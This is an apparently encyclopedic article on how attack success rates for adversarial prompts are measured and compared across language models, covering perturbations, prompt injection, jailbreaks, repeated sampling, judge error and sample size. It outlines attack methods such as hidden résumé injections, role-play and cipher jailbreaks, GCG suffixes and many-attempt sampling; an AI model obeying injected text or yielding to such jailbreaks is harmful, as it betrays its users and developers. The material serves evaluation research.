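# Success rates of adversarial prompts across language models and task types

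## Adversarial prompts and how their success is counted

An adversarial prompt is input text that someone has chosen or altered to make a language model behave against the intent of its user or developer. A language model is a neural network that takes in text (the prompt) and produces text (the response); chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers, where a change too slight for a person to notice could alter an image's label, and later in speech recognition and game-playing systems (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2025).

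Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or goals that a judge counts as successes. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. An ASR of 40% can mean quite different things in two studies, because they may target different behaviour and divide by different totals.

### Three kinds of attack

A perturbation attack makes a small change to the wording of a question, without changing its meaning, to get a model to answer incorrectly. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes this sample school problem: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person eats 96/16 = 6. An attacker might misspell "cookies", replace "shared" with a synonym, or add a sentence about Beth's bicycle. The answer is still 6, so a model that answered 6 before and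 now answers 8 has failed. If the attacker instead changed two dozen to three dozen, the right answer would become 9, and a model that answered 9 would be correct.

Edits made automatically by a program often break this condition by changing the right answer. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) re-scored automatic attacks under a stricter definition of success that excludes such edits. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one attack's success rate against GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, fell from 94.9% to 6%. The sample had only 100 examples, but a gap that large is not sampling noise.

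*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts perturbations into four levels: typos within words, replacement of whole words, irrelevant sentences added at the end, and rephrasing like that produced by translating a prompt into English from another language. It alters only the instruction that precedes a set of questions, so one altered instruction can spoil many answers. Such perturbations need not come from an attacker. The stated aim was to imitate ordinary users' mistakes, and at least 85% of the people surveyed found the altered prompts acceptable.

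In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in the data that the model reads. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pairs a short passage on meteorology with a question about what causes precipitation to fall. The passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, so the right answer is "gravity". Now suppose that the passage comes from a web page whose owner has added a line at the bottom telling any model that reads it to print only the word "umbrella". If the model prints "umbrella", the injection has succeeded.

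*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls answering the question the target task and printing the word the injected task. Write $s$ for the instruction, $x$ for the data and $f$ for the model. Without an attack, the application computes $f(s \oplus x)$, where $\oplus$ joins two strings end to end. The attacker cannot change $s$ but can replace $x$ with compromised data $\tilde{x}$, and succeeds if $f(s \oplus \tilde{x})$ carries out the injected task. The paper's running example is a job applicant who adds a line to a résumé, perhaps in white letters on a white background, so that a screening program reports a qualification the applicant lacks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which lets an attacker who controls the data insert instructions.

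A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. For a harmless stand-in, imagine a homework program whose developer has told it never to give out final answers. A pupil asks how many cookies each person eats, and the program declines. The pupil then poses as a teacher checking the answer key, and the program replies "6". In the actual studies the request is for something dangerous or abusive, and the disguises that NIST lists include role-play, ciphers, uncommon languages, and strings of characters that a search algorithm has found. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, writes the procedure as

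$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j), \qquad \text{success if } \mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}.$$

The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to the harmful request, the model $M$ responds to the result, and the judge compares the response with the original request. The judge does not see the transformed request, since $T$ may have altered the text too much for anyone to recognize the intent.

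Writers disagree about how to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition uses "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the system's own user, including jailbreaks, and "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that a third party plants in a document or web page. The useful distinction for someone reading results is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection.

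Most research on attacks covers jailbreaks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected 932 papers on attacks and found jailbreaks in 712 and prompt injection in 192. They also found 29 names for one algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), across 376 papers. GCG searches for a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, to append to a request. Because naming is so inconsistent, an attack's name doesn't reliably show whether two studies ran the same attack.

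### Size, family, training and release date

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A model family is a set of models that one developer built to a similar design, usually in several sizes. Howe and colleagues use two families. Pythia, a research family with public training data, ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Comparing sizes within a family controls for more of the other differences between models than comparing models from different families, particularly in Pythia, whose training is consistent across sizes.

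The comparison is harder for commercial models because companies often do not disclose parameter counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates these counts from how many facts a model can recall. Even a published count can be ambiguous. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them in any one pass.

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token across a very large quantity of internet text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it on sample requests with good responses (instruction tuning), and often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response people prefer. A model with "instruct" or "chat" in its name has usually been through these later stages. Safety training uses similar methods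 to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak rate means little for a base model because it has no trained refusals to bypass, but a perturbation attack can be meaningfully tested on any model that can do the task.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on school mathematics and estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, more than seven million times smaller, thanks in part to good synthetic training data. Reasoning scores for a given model size have risen, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no significant gain over time in the facts a model of a given size can recall. It covered 100 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) from 2023 to 2026.

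Newer models tend to be larger, more capable and more thoroughly safety-trained, so a correlation between size and safety doesn't show which of these differences made models safer. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tried to separate size from release date. They gave 72 models 270 undisguised harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and recorded how often a judge model found a breach of medical ethics. In a regression on 45 open-weight models, violation rates were 10.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in size (on a log scale) at equal release date, and 13 points lower for each standard deviation later in release date at equal size. Size still leaves a good deal unexplained, since Meta's Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters. The regression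 also doesn't include the amount of safety training each model received, and release date may largely be a proxy for it.

### Tasks and the datasets that recur

Studies of mathematical reasoning mostly start from GSM8K, the source of the problem about Beth's cookies. Cobbe and colleagues paid people to write about 8,500 school math problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and set aside 1,319 of them for testing. MATH is a larger set of much harder problems from school competitions. Both suit attack studies because a program can check a final answer against the key.

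Both have also been public since 2021, long enough to appear in training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined four small open models and found signs of memorised text in between 21% and 78% of GSM8K samples, depending on the model. It found none in a variant that kept the same problems but redefined the arithmetic operators, which no model could have seen in training. Memorisation can mislead perturbation studies because a model that reproduces a memorised solution scores well on the original problem but may fail a reworded one. The failure then looks like sensitivity to wording, even though the model could not reliably solve the original problem. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) paraphrases the whole test set but keeps every number and answer, so the new wording does not directly match text memorised verbatim from the original.

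Reading comprehension questions usually come from SQuAD, which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Scoring often uses F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 combines precision $p$ (the share of the response's words that belong to the right answer) and recall $r$ (the share of the right answer's words that the response contains) as $2pr/(p+r)$. A model that answers "under gravity" when the right answer is "gravity" gets a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. An attack on SQuAD can therefore partly succeed, by lowering a response's F1 without reducing it to zero.

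GLUE is a collection of short classification tests. Zhu and colleagues use eight of its tasks, including SST-2 (is this film-review sentence positive or negative?), CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?), QQP (do these two questions ask the same thing?) and MNLI (does this sentence follow from that one, contradict it, or neither?). Most of the tasks have two labels, so guessing scores around 50% when the labels are balanced. A clean accuracy of 60% on a two-label task therefore reflects far less ability than 60% on GSM8K.

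Jailbreak studies draw on sets of harmful requests, most often AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. HarmBench has 510 behaviours that a model should refuse to assist. These requests have no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes. For coding tasks, tests can determine whether a program works, but deciding whether it is malicious takes judgement. In agent tasks, a model acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, and the result of each action goes into its next prompt. The agent benchmarks InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629) plant instructions in what the tools return. Iyer and colleagues mapped attacks on a grid of targets and techniques, where HarmBench shared no cell with these two agent benchmarks, so a model's HarmBench result does not measure its resistance to injected instructions.

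### From accuracy to success rates

For tasks with a right answer, let $C$ be clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack, and let $A$ be accuracy on the same items under attack. The simplest measure is the absolute drop, $C - A$. Zhu and colleagues thought this misleading across datasets with different starting points and scoring rules, and introduced the performance drop rate:

$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{A}{C}.$$

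ASR for this kind of task usually counts individual items. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) gives a standard definition, which in words is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{items right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{items right before the attack}}.$$

Suppose a strong model and a weak one face the same 100 problems, and the attack only turns right answers into wrong ones.

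| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 80 | 40 |
| Right under attack | 60 | 20 |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 20 points |
| Performance drop rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| ASR over items first right | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong under attack, out of all 100 | 40% | 80% |

The two models are equally fragile by absolute drop. By drop rate, the weak model is twice as fragile, because it lost half of its original accuracy while the strong model lost a quarter. The weak model's figure in the bottom row is also twice the strong model's, but 60 of its 80 errors were there before the attack. A study that reported 80% as a success rate would be counting errors the attack didn't cause.

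Counting only the items that a model got right before the attack removes those errors. Howe and colleagues insist on this because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a wrong answer under attack came from a lack of robustness or a lack of capability. They apply the same rule to jailbreaks by testing only requests that the model refused when they were undisguised. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model in their study refused 55.6% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98.1%. If they had counted all requests, the smallest model's success rate for attacks would have started at about 44%.

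ASR and PDR agree in the table only because no wrong answer became right, although some usually do. Suppose the attack makes the strong model fail 25 problems it had solved and, by luck, solve 5 it had failed. Accuracy again goes from 80 to 60 and PDR is still 0.25, but ASR is 25/80, or about 31%. PDR can also be negative, if the altered wording happens to raise accuracy, but ASR cannot. Some studies make the two measures identical by never attacking items that the model already gets wrong. *SemRoDe* (2024), for example, records such items as skipped, leaves them out of the ASR, and counts them as errors in accuracy under attack.

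Restricting the count also makes the two models harder to compare. The weak model's 40 solved problems are probably the easier ones, so its 50% and the strong model's 25% describe different sets of problems. Comparing the models only on problems that both first solved would fix this but leave a smaller sample. The number of attempts also matters, since an attacker who gets ten tries at each item will succeed more often than one who gets a single try.

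A model's lack of ability can raise or lower an attack's measured success rate. On a mathematics problem, a weak model's errors inflate any count of wrong answers. But in prompt injection and jailbreaks, a model too weak to carry out the injected task, or to write a coherent answer to a harmful question, will look resistant. Liu and colleagues therefore report, alongside a plain attack success value, a matching rate that compares the model's response under attack with its response when given the injected task directly. If a small and a large model are equally easy to mislead, the large one will tend to look safer when wrong answers are counted and more dangerous when completed injected tasks are counted.

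## When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when two ASRs can be compared. It gives the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about future patients, so the two percentages matter as estimates of survival in a wider population. It would not be valid to compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, and the paper argues that jailbreak studies often make comparisons of that kind.

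### What the rate estimates

An experiment's ASR estimates a probability, and three choices determine which one. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of attack goals that the test requests stand for. In a jailbreak study, a goal is a harmful request before anyone disguises it. The success criterion $S$ is the rule for what truly counts as success, as an ideal expert would apply it. The attack conditions cover the rest, including what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets and how the model's operator has configured it. If $g$ is a goal from $\mathcal{D}$ and $R$ is the response that the attack obtains under those conditions, the attack success probability is

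$$a = \Pr_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[S(R, g) = 1\right].$$

Researchers do not observe $a$ directly, but estimate it using a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $S$. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing the resulting ASRs. It must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must accurately measure its own probability (measurement validity). Running the same procedure on both models does not guarantee either condition.

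The list of test requests can include some that are acceptable to answer. Chu and colleagues ran a large jailbreak evaluation with 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, including requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests under "political activities" and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and took it as a failure of the policy. Much of that figure may come from models answering acceptable questions.

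Success rates are also hard to compare across kinds of task, because nobody has calibrated the requests to be equally difficult. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about hate speech, it may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content requests may be easier to pass off as innocent. The comparison is better justified if both sets of requests come from logs of real use, because the difference then describes how often each problem arises in practice. It still doesn't show that the model is inherently weaker on one subject.

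Studies that report an attack success rate (ASR) may have measured it under different conditions. The ASR of an attack tuned on the model under test measures a different probability from the ASR of a transfer attack, which is built on another model. *PromptRobust* included transferred prompts. Studies also differ in how they combine results from several attack templates. Suppose one template works on the first 50 of 100 requests and another works on the other 50. The best single template has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every request. Published work has used "Top-1" ASR for both measures.

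### Success in K attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the probability of at least one success in $K = 392$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$.

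Huang and colleagues proposed an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its tokens. For each request, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge assessed only that one. On Llama 2 13B Chat, this attack had an attack success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG. But GCG had received a single response per request, from the last of its 500 search steps. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an apples-to-oranges comparison and suggest that a fairer one would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate suffixes worked. The published figures don't show whether Generation Exploitation would still have the higher rate.

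They also tested how much the settings themselves mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random. The rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At low temperature, some requests almost always succeeded and many essentially never did. Higher temperature lowered the success probability of many requests but raised that of others slightly above zero, and a small probability is enough when there are 49 attempts.

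Two models with the same single-attempt ASR can have very different ASRs after repeated attempts. As an extreme example, suppose model A always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while model B complies with each request 20% of the time. Both have a single-attempt ASR of 20%. After ten attempts per request, A's ASR is still 20%, but B's is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The formula holds for each request separately, and applying it to a model's average ASR will generally overstate the ASR after repeated attempts.

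Repeated attempts can give plain requests a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0 and drew 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges, and the dubious requests on the list presumably raise all of these figures. Even so, the original study's 31% baseline for undisguised requests is a poor standard for judging methods that were allowed about 50 attempts, because it came from only one response per request.

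### How success grows with the number of attempts

If every request had the same $p$, each extra attempt would multiply the expected share of unbroken requests by $1-p$, so that share would shrink exponentially. Measured curves are usually much flatter. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined Pythia models attempting 128 problems from MATH and several well-known chatbots under repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. Failures fell exponentially on each problem or request, but the average over the set mostly followed a power law, falling in proportion to $K^{-b}$ after $K$ attempts, for some constant $b$. With $b = 0.3$, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to halve the share of unbroken requests.

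The two findings are consistent because requests differ so much in $p$. The easy ones succeed early, and the curve then depends on requests with very small $p$. If there are enough of these, the average failure rate falls slowly, even though each request's own probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

Ranking attacks by their success on a single attempt is unreliable, because the order can change with more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One used adversarial suffixes from a trained model, and the other randomly altered letters and capitalization. The trained attack did better on the first attempt, but the random one had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random attack had a success rate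 of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained one.

Feng and colleagues also tried to predict success after 1,000 attempts from only 100. The obvious method takes each request's observed success rate $p$ and computes $1-(1-p)^K$, with $K = 1{,}000$. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average and were never too high. A request with a true success rate of 0.002 has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, in which case the method predicts that it will never succeed. Its actual chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts is 86%. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution to the success probabilities of all the requests, which cut the average error to 1.66 points.

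A theory from Harvard's Kempner Institute adds that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the share of requests that survive $K$ attempts, which is the average of $(1-p)^K$ over all requests. What happens at large $K$ depends on the most resistant requests. If some have a $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, the surviving share falls roughly as $K^{-\nu}$, where a larger $\nu$ means that such requests are rarer. If the attack raises every request to at least some floor $p_{\min}$, the share falls as

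$$C\,K^{-\nu}e^{-\mu K}, \qquad \mu = -\ln(1-p_{\min}),$$

with $C$ a constant. The exponential factor soon dominates. With a floor of 1%, fewer than 0.7% of requests survive 500 attempts. In their experiments, the curve was polynomial when they added no adversarial text. Under attack it became much steeper for a weaker model, Llama 3.2 3B, but stayed close to polynomial for a stronger GPT model.

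Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a less interesting explanation for the steep part. Any finite test set has a hardest request. Once all the others have succeeded, the curve depends only on that request, and the failure rate for a single request always falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, smaller subsets of requests turned exponential sooner, as this explanation predicts. Biroli studied a different kind of attack, which adds independent random changes to each attempt, and Biroli's model excludes search-based attacks such as GCG. The objection therefore doesn't refute the Kempner result, but the far end of such a curve could reflect the size of the test set as much as the language model. Either way, a comparison at one value of $K$ may not hold at another.

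### Errors by the judge

Let $a$ be the true success probability on a single attempt. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Real successes make up a fraction $a$ of the responses and contribute $\text{TPR}\cdot a$ to the reported rate. Failures make up the other $1-a$ and contribute $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$. The expected ASR is therefore

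$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet their scores differ by 14 points. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability $a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
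| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge is too strict with model A and too lenient with model B. A larger sample wouldn't help, since it would only estimate 0.46 and 0.60 more precisely.

Judges make more errors on some models than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that the judges scoring their jailbreaks often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as compliance but rarely made this error with other models. Their rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

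False positives distort the ASR most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is $a = 0.01$, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 gives an expected ASR of nearly 6%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false. A well-defended model can therefore look several times more vulnerable than it is, while the same error rates barely distort the ASR of a poorly defended one.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge examines every response and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, independently each time, then 392 safe responses give a 98% chance of at least one false report of a jailbreak. Such mistakes may also have inflated the 83% for plain requests, because text sampled at a temperature of 2.0 can be garbled and hard to judge.

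*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under several attacks. A first judge had flagged all the responses as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. On a balanced subset, other widely used judges did little better than guessing. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts went from the highest ASR to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flags that people upheld. The sample left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including plain refusals that any judge should recognize, so these results don't mean that judges are near chance on all responses. The correction also removes false positives but can't restore successes that the judge missed.

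Judges vary widely in how much they over-report attack success. In Biroli's study, human reviewers checked two judges' flags on a small Qwen2.5 model without knowing the judges' decisions. The reviewers upheld 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of the other's.

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for $a$:

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

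*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the observed ASR in place of the expected one and error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. With separate error rates for each model, it gives 0.5 for both models in the table. Pooling the labels and using the average rates, 0.83 and 0.23, instead gives corrected values of 0.38 and 0.62, which widens the gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

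*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data, although the judges were marking biology answers rather than jailbreaks. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. A different correction, fitted to each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator, $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, for each model, since a small denominator magnifies any error in the estimates. That check is necessary but not sufficient, because the shared correction still fails in the table above, where the denominator is 0.60 for both models.

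### Sampling error and clean results

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR measured on a finite list of requests is uncertain. For $n$ independent requests, its standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which is 5 percentage points when $a = 0.5$ and $n = 100$. If two models are each tested on a different set of 100 requests, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same requests and comparing the results request by request often reduces this uncertainty.

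Zero successes need separate treatment, because the standard error formula then gives zero, as if the rate were known exactly. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$. Zero harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 requests therefore give an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

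Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many prompts a test needs so that a model with a given harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing with no harmful responses.

| True harm rate | Prompts needed | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |

Kaur accepts Chouldechova and colleagues' criticisms but rejects the conclusion, which some people draw from them, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. On this view, a benchmark supports some claims and not others, and anyone can calculate which before running it. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of nearly 14. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

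Kaur adds that at a rate of 1% a clean result carries more evidence than a single observed harm. This is true but less surprising than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful responses in 520, so even one harmful response favours the lower rate, as Kaur's own formula shows. The table is the stronger part of the reply, and it also shows how little evidence a clean result provides about rare and catastrophic harms.

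Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the harm rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a study needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. A report that a new version "halved" a harm rate of this size on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

These calculations assume independent trials, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the rest. The usual adjustment divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average family size and $\rho$ is the correlation within families. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

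Sampling several responses to one prompt raises the same problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described four failures among 328 prompts, but its testers sampled five responses to each. The share of responses that failed would be closer to what users would encounter, but the figures give only the share of prompts that produced a failure. Kaur counts a hundred attempts as one trial if the attacker adjusts each one based on the last, because the attempts then depend on each other.

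A clean result also applies only to the requests and attack tested. It doesn't limit how often a different attack could succeed, and a weak attack would produce a clean result even on a vulnerable model. Kaur therefore recommends running the same procedure on a model known to be vulnerable and estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable models. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5, so a high ASR alone doesn't make an attack a good test of safety.

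### Questions for any comparison

- What counts as a success, and what is the denominator?
- Did both models face the same requests or problems? If the comparison is between tasks, what makes the items equally hard?
- How many attempts did the attacker get at each item, and did one success among them suffice?
- Did the attacker tune the attack to each model, or carry it over from another?
- Who or what judged the responses, and what were its two error rates for each model and each attack?
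- How many independent items does the rate rest on, and is the gap larger than chance would produce?
- If a rate is near zero, did the same attack work on a model already known to be vulnerable?

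## Benchmarks that perturb the wording of many tasks

Zhu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark *PromptRobust*, first called PromptBench, compares eight tasks by running the same attacks on all of them. Eight of its 13 datasets are GLUE classification sets. The others are SQuAD V2, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; two translation sets; and DeepMind's Mathematics dataset, with exercises from algebra to calculus. Later perturbation studies still reuse the benchmark's prompts and its drop rate metric.

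### How PromptRobust alters an instruction

*PromptRobust* applies seven attacks to the instruction. TextBugger and DeepWordBug introduce typos, while TextFooler and BertAttack replace words with near-synonyms. CheckList appends a string of ten random characters, and StressTest appends a phrase such as "and true is true". The seventh attack uses instructions translated into English from six other languages.

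Write $P$ for the instruction, $x$ for a question and $y$ for its right answer. The attack looks for the change $\delta$, from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted changes, that does the most damage over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\left[f(P+\delta,\, x),\, y\right].$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong its response is. Finding one altered instruction took about 100 passes through a dataset on average, so Zhu and colleagues used samples of the datasets, including 160 mathematics problems and 200 SQuAD V2 questions.

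The researchers started with nine models and dropped three that could not do the tasks even without an attack. For five of the remaining six, they attacked 12 instructions per dataset in seven ways, producing 84 altered instructions for each pairing of model and dataset, or 4,788 across all 57 pairings. The sixth model, GPT-4, was too expensive to attack directly, so they tested it on the instructions altered to mislead ChatGPT. Two of the five, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B-chat, have no results for mathematics, SQuAD V2 and translation because their output on those tasks was meaningless.

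### Which tasks lost most

The table gives average performance drop rates, based on F1 for SQuAD V2 and on accuracy for the other datasets. Cells with two figures show the results for the two attacks in the order above.

| Dataset | Typos | Word substitution | Appended text | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.18, 0.14 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.15, 0.13 | 0.23 |
| SQuAD V2 (reading) | 0.09, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.08 |
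| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.21, 0.12 | 0.21, 0.40 | 0.13, 0.03 | 0.20 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.25, 0.18 | 0.35, 0.34 | 0.22, 0.15 | 0.28 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.39, 0.27 | 0.43, 0.45 | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.34 |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer this question?) | 0.38, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.40 |

Every attack reduced performance more on mathematics than on reading comprehension (SQuAD V2). Word substitution cut accuracy on mathematics by nearly half and F1 on SQuAD V2 by between a quarter and a third. Appended text hardly affected SQuAD V2. By these averages, classification was no more robust than mathematics, since performance fell more on QNLI under all seven attacks and on CoLA under six.

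But the classification averages include Vicuna and Llama2, by far the most fragile models in the study, and the averages for mathematics and SQuAD V2 do not. Averaging only the four models that have results on every dataset gives 0.20 for mathematics, 0.17 for QNLI, 0.16 for both SQuAD V2 and CoLA, and 0.12 for SST-2. Among these four models, mathematics lost the most, but only slightly more than reading comprehension.

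Mathematics' lead also depends on measuring losses as a fraction of clean accuracy. Three of the four models have published clean scores, and they solved only 13% to 15% of the mathematics problems before any attack. A drop rate of 0.49 is therefore about seven percentage points, or 11 of the 160 problems. Their clean F1 on SQuAD V2 ranged from 68 to 90, so a drop rate of 0.25 is about 20 points. Measured in points, reading comprehension lost around three times as much as mathematics.

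Word substitution may also have changed the meaning of some instructions. One altered mathematics instruction asked the model to calculate "the address" instead of "the answer". Zhu and colleagues had five people check a sample of 100 altered instructions, then recalculated the results without the ones the checkers rejected. The drop rates for word substitution on mathematics fell only slightly, to 0.45 and 0.39. However, the checkers were lenient, accepting an instruction to resolve a "mathematical answer" where the original said "question".

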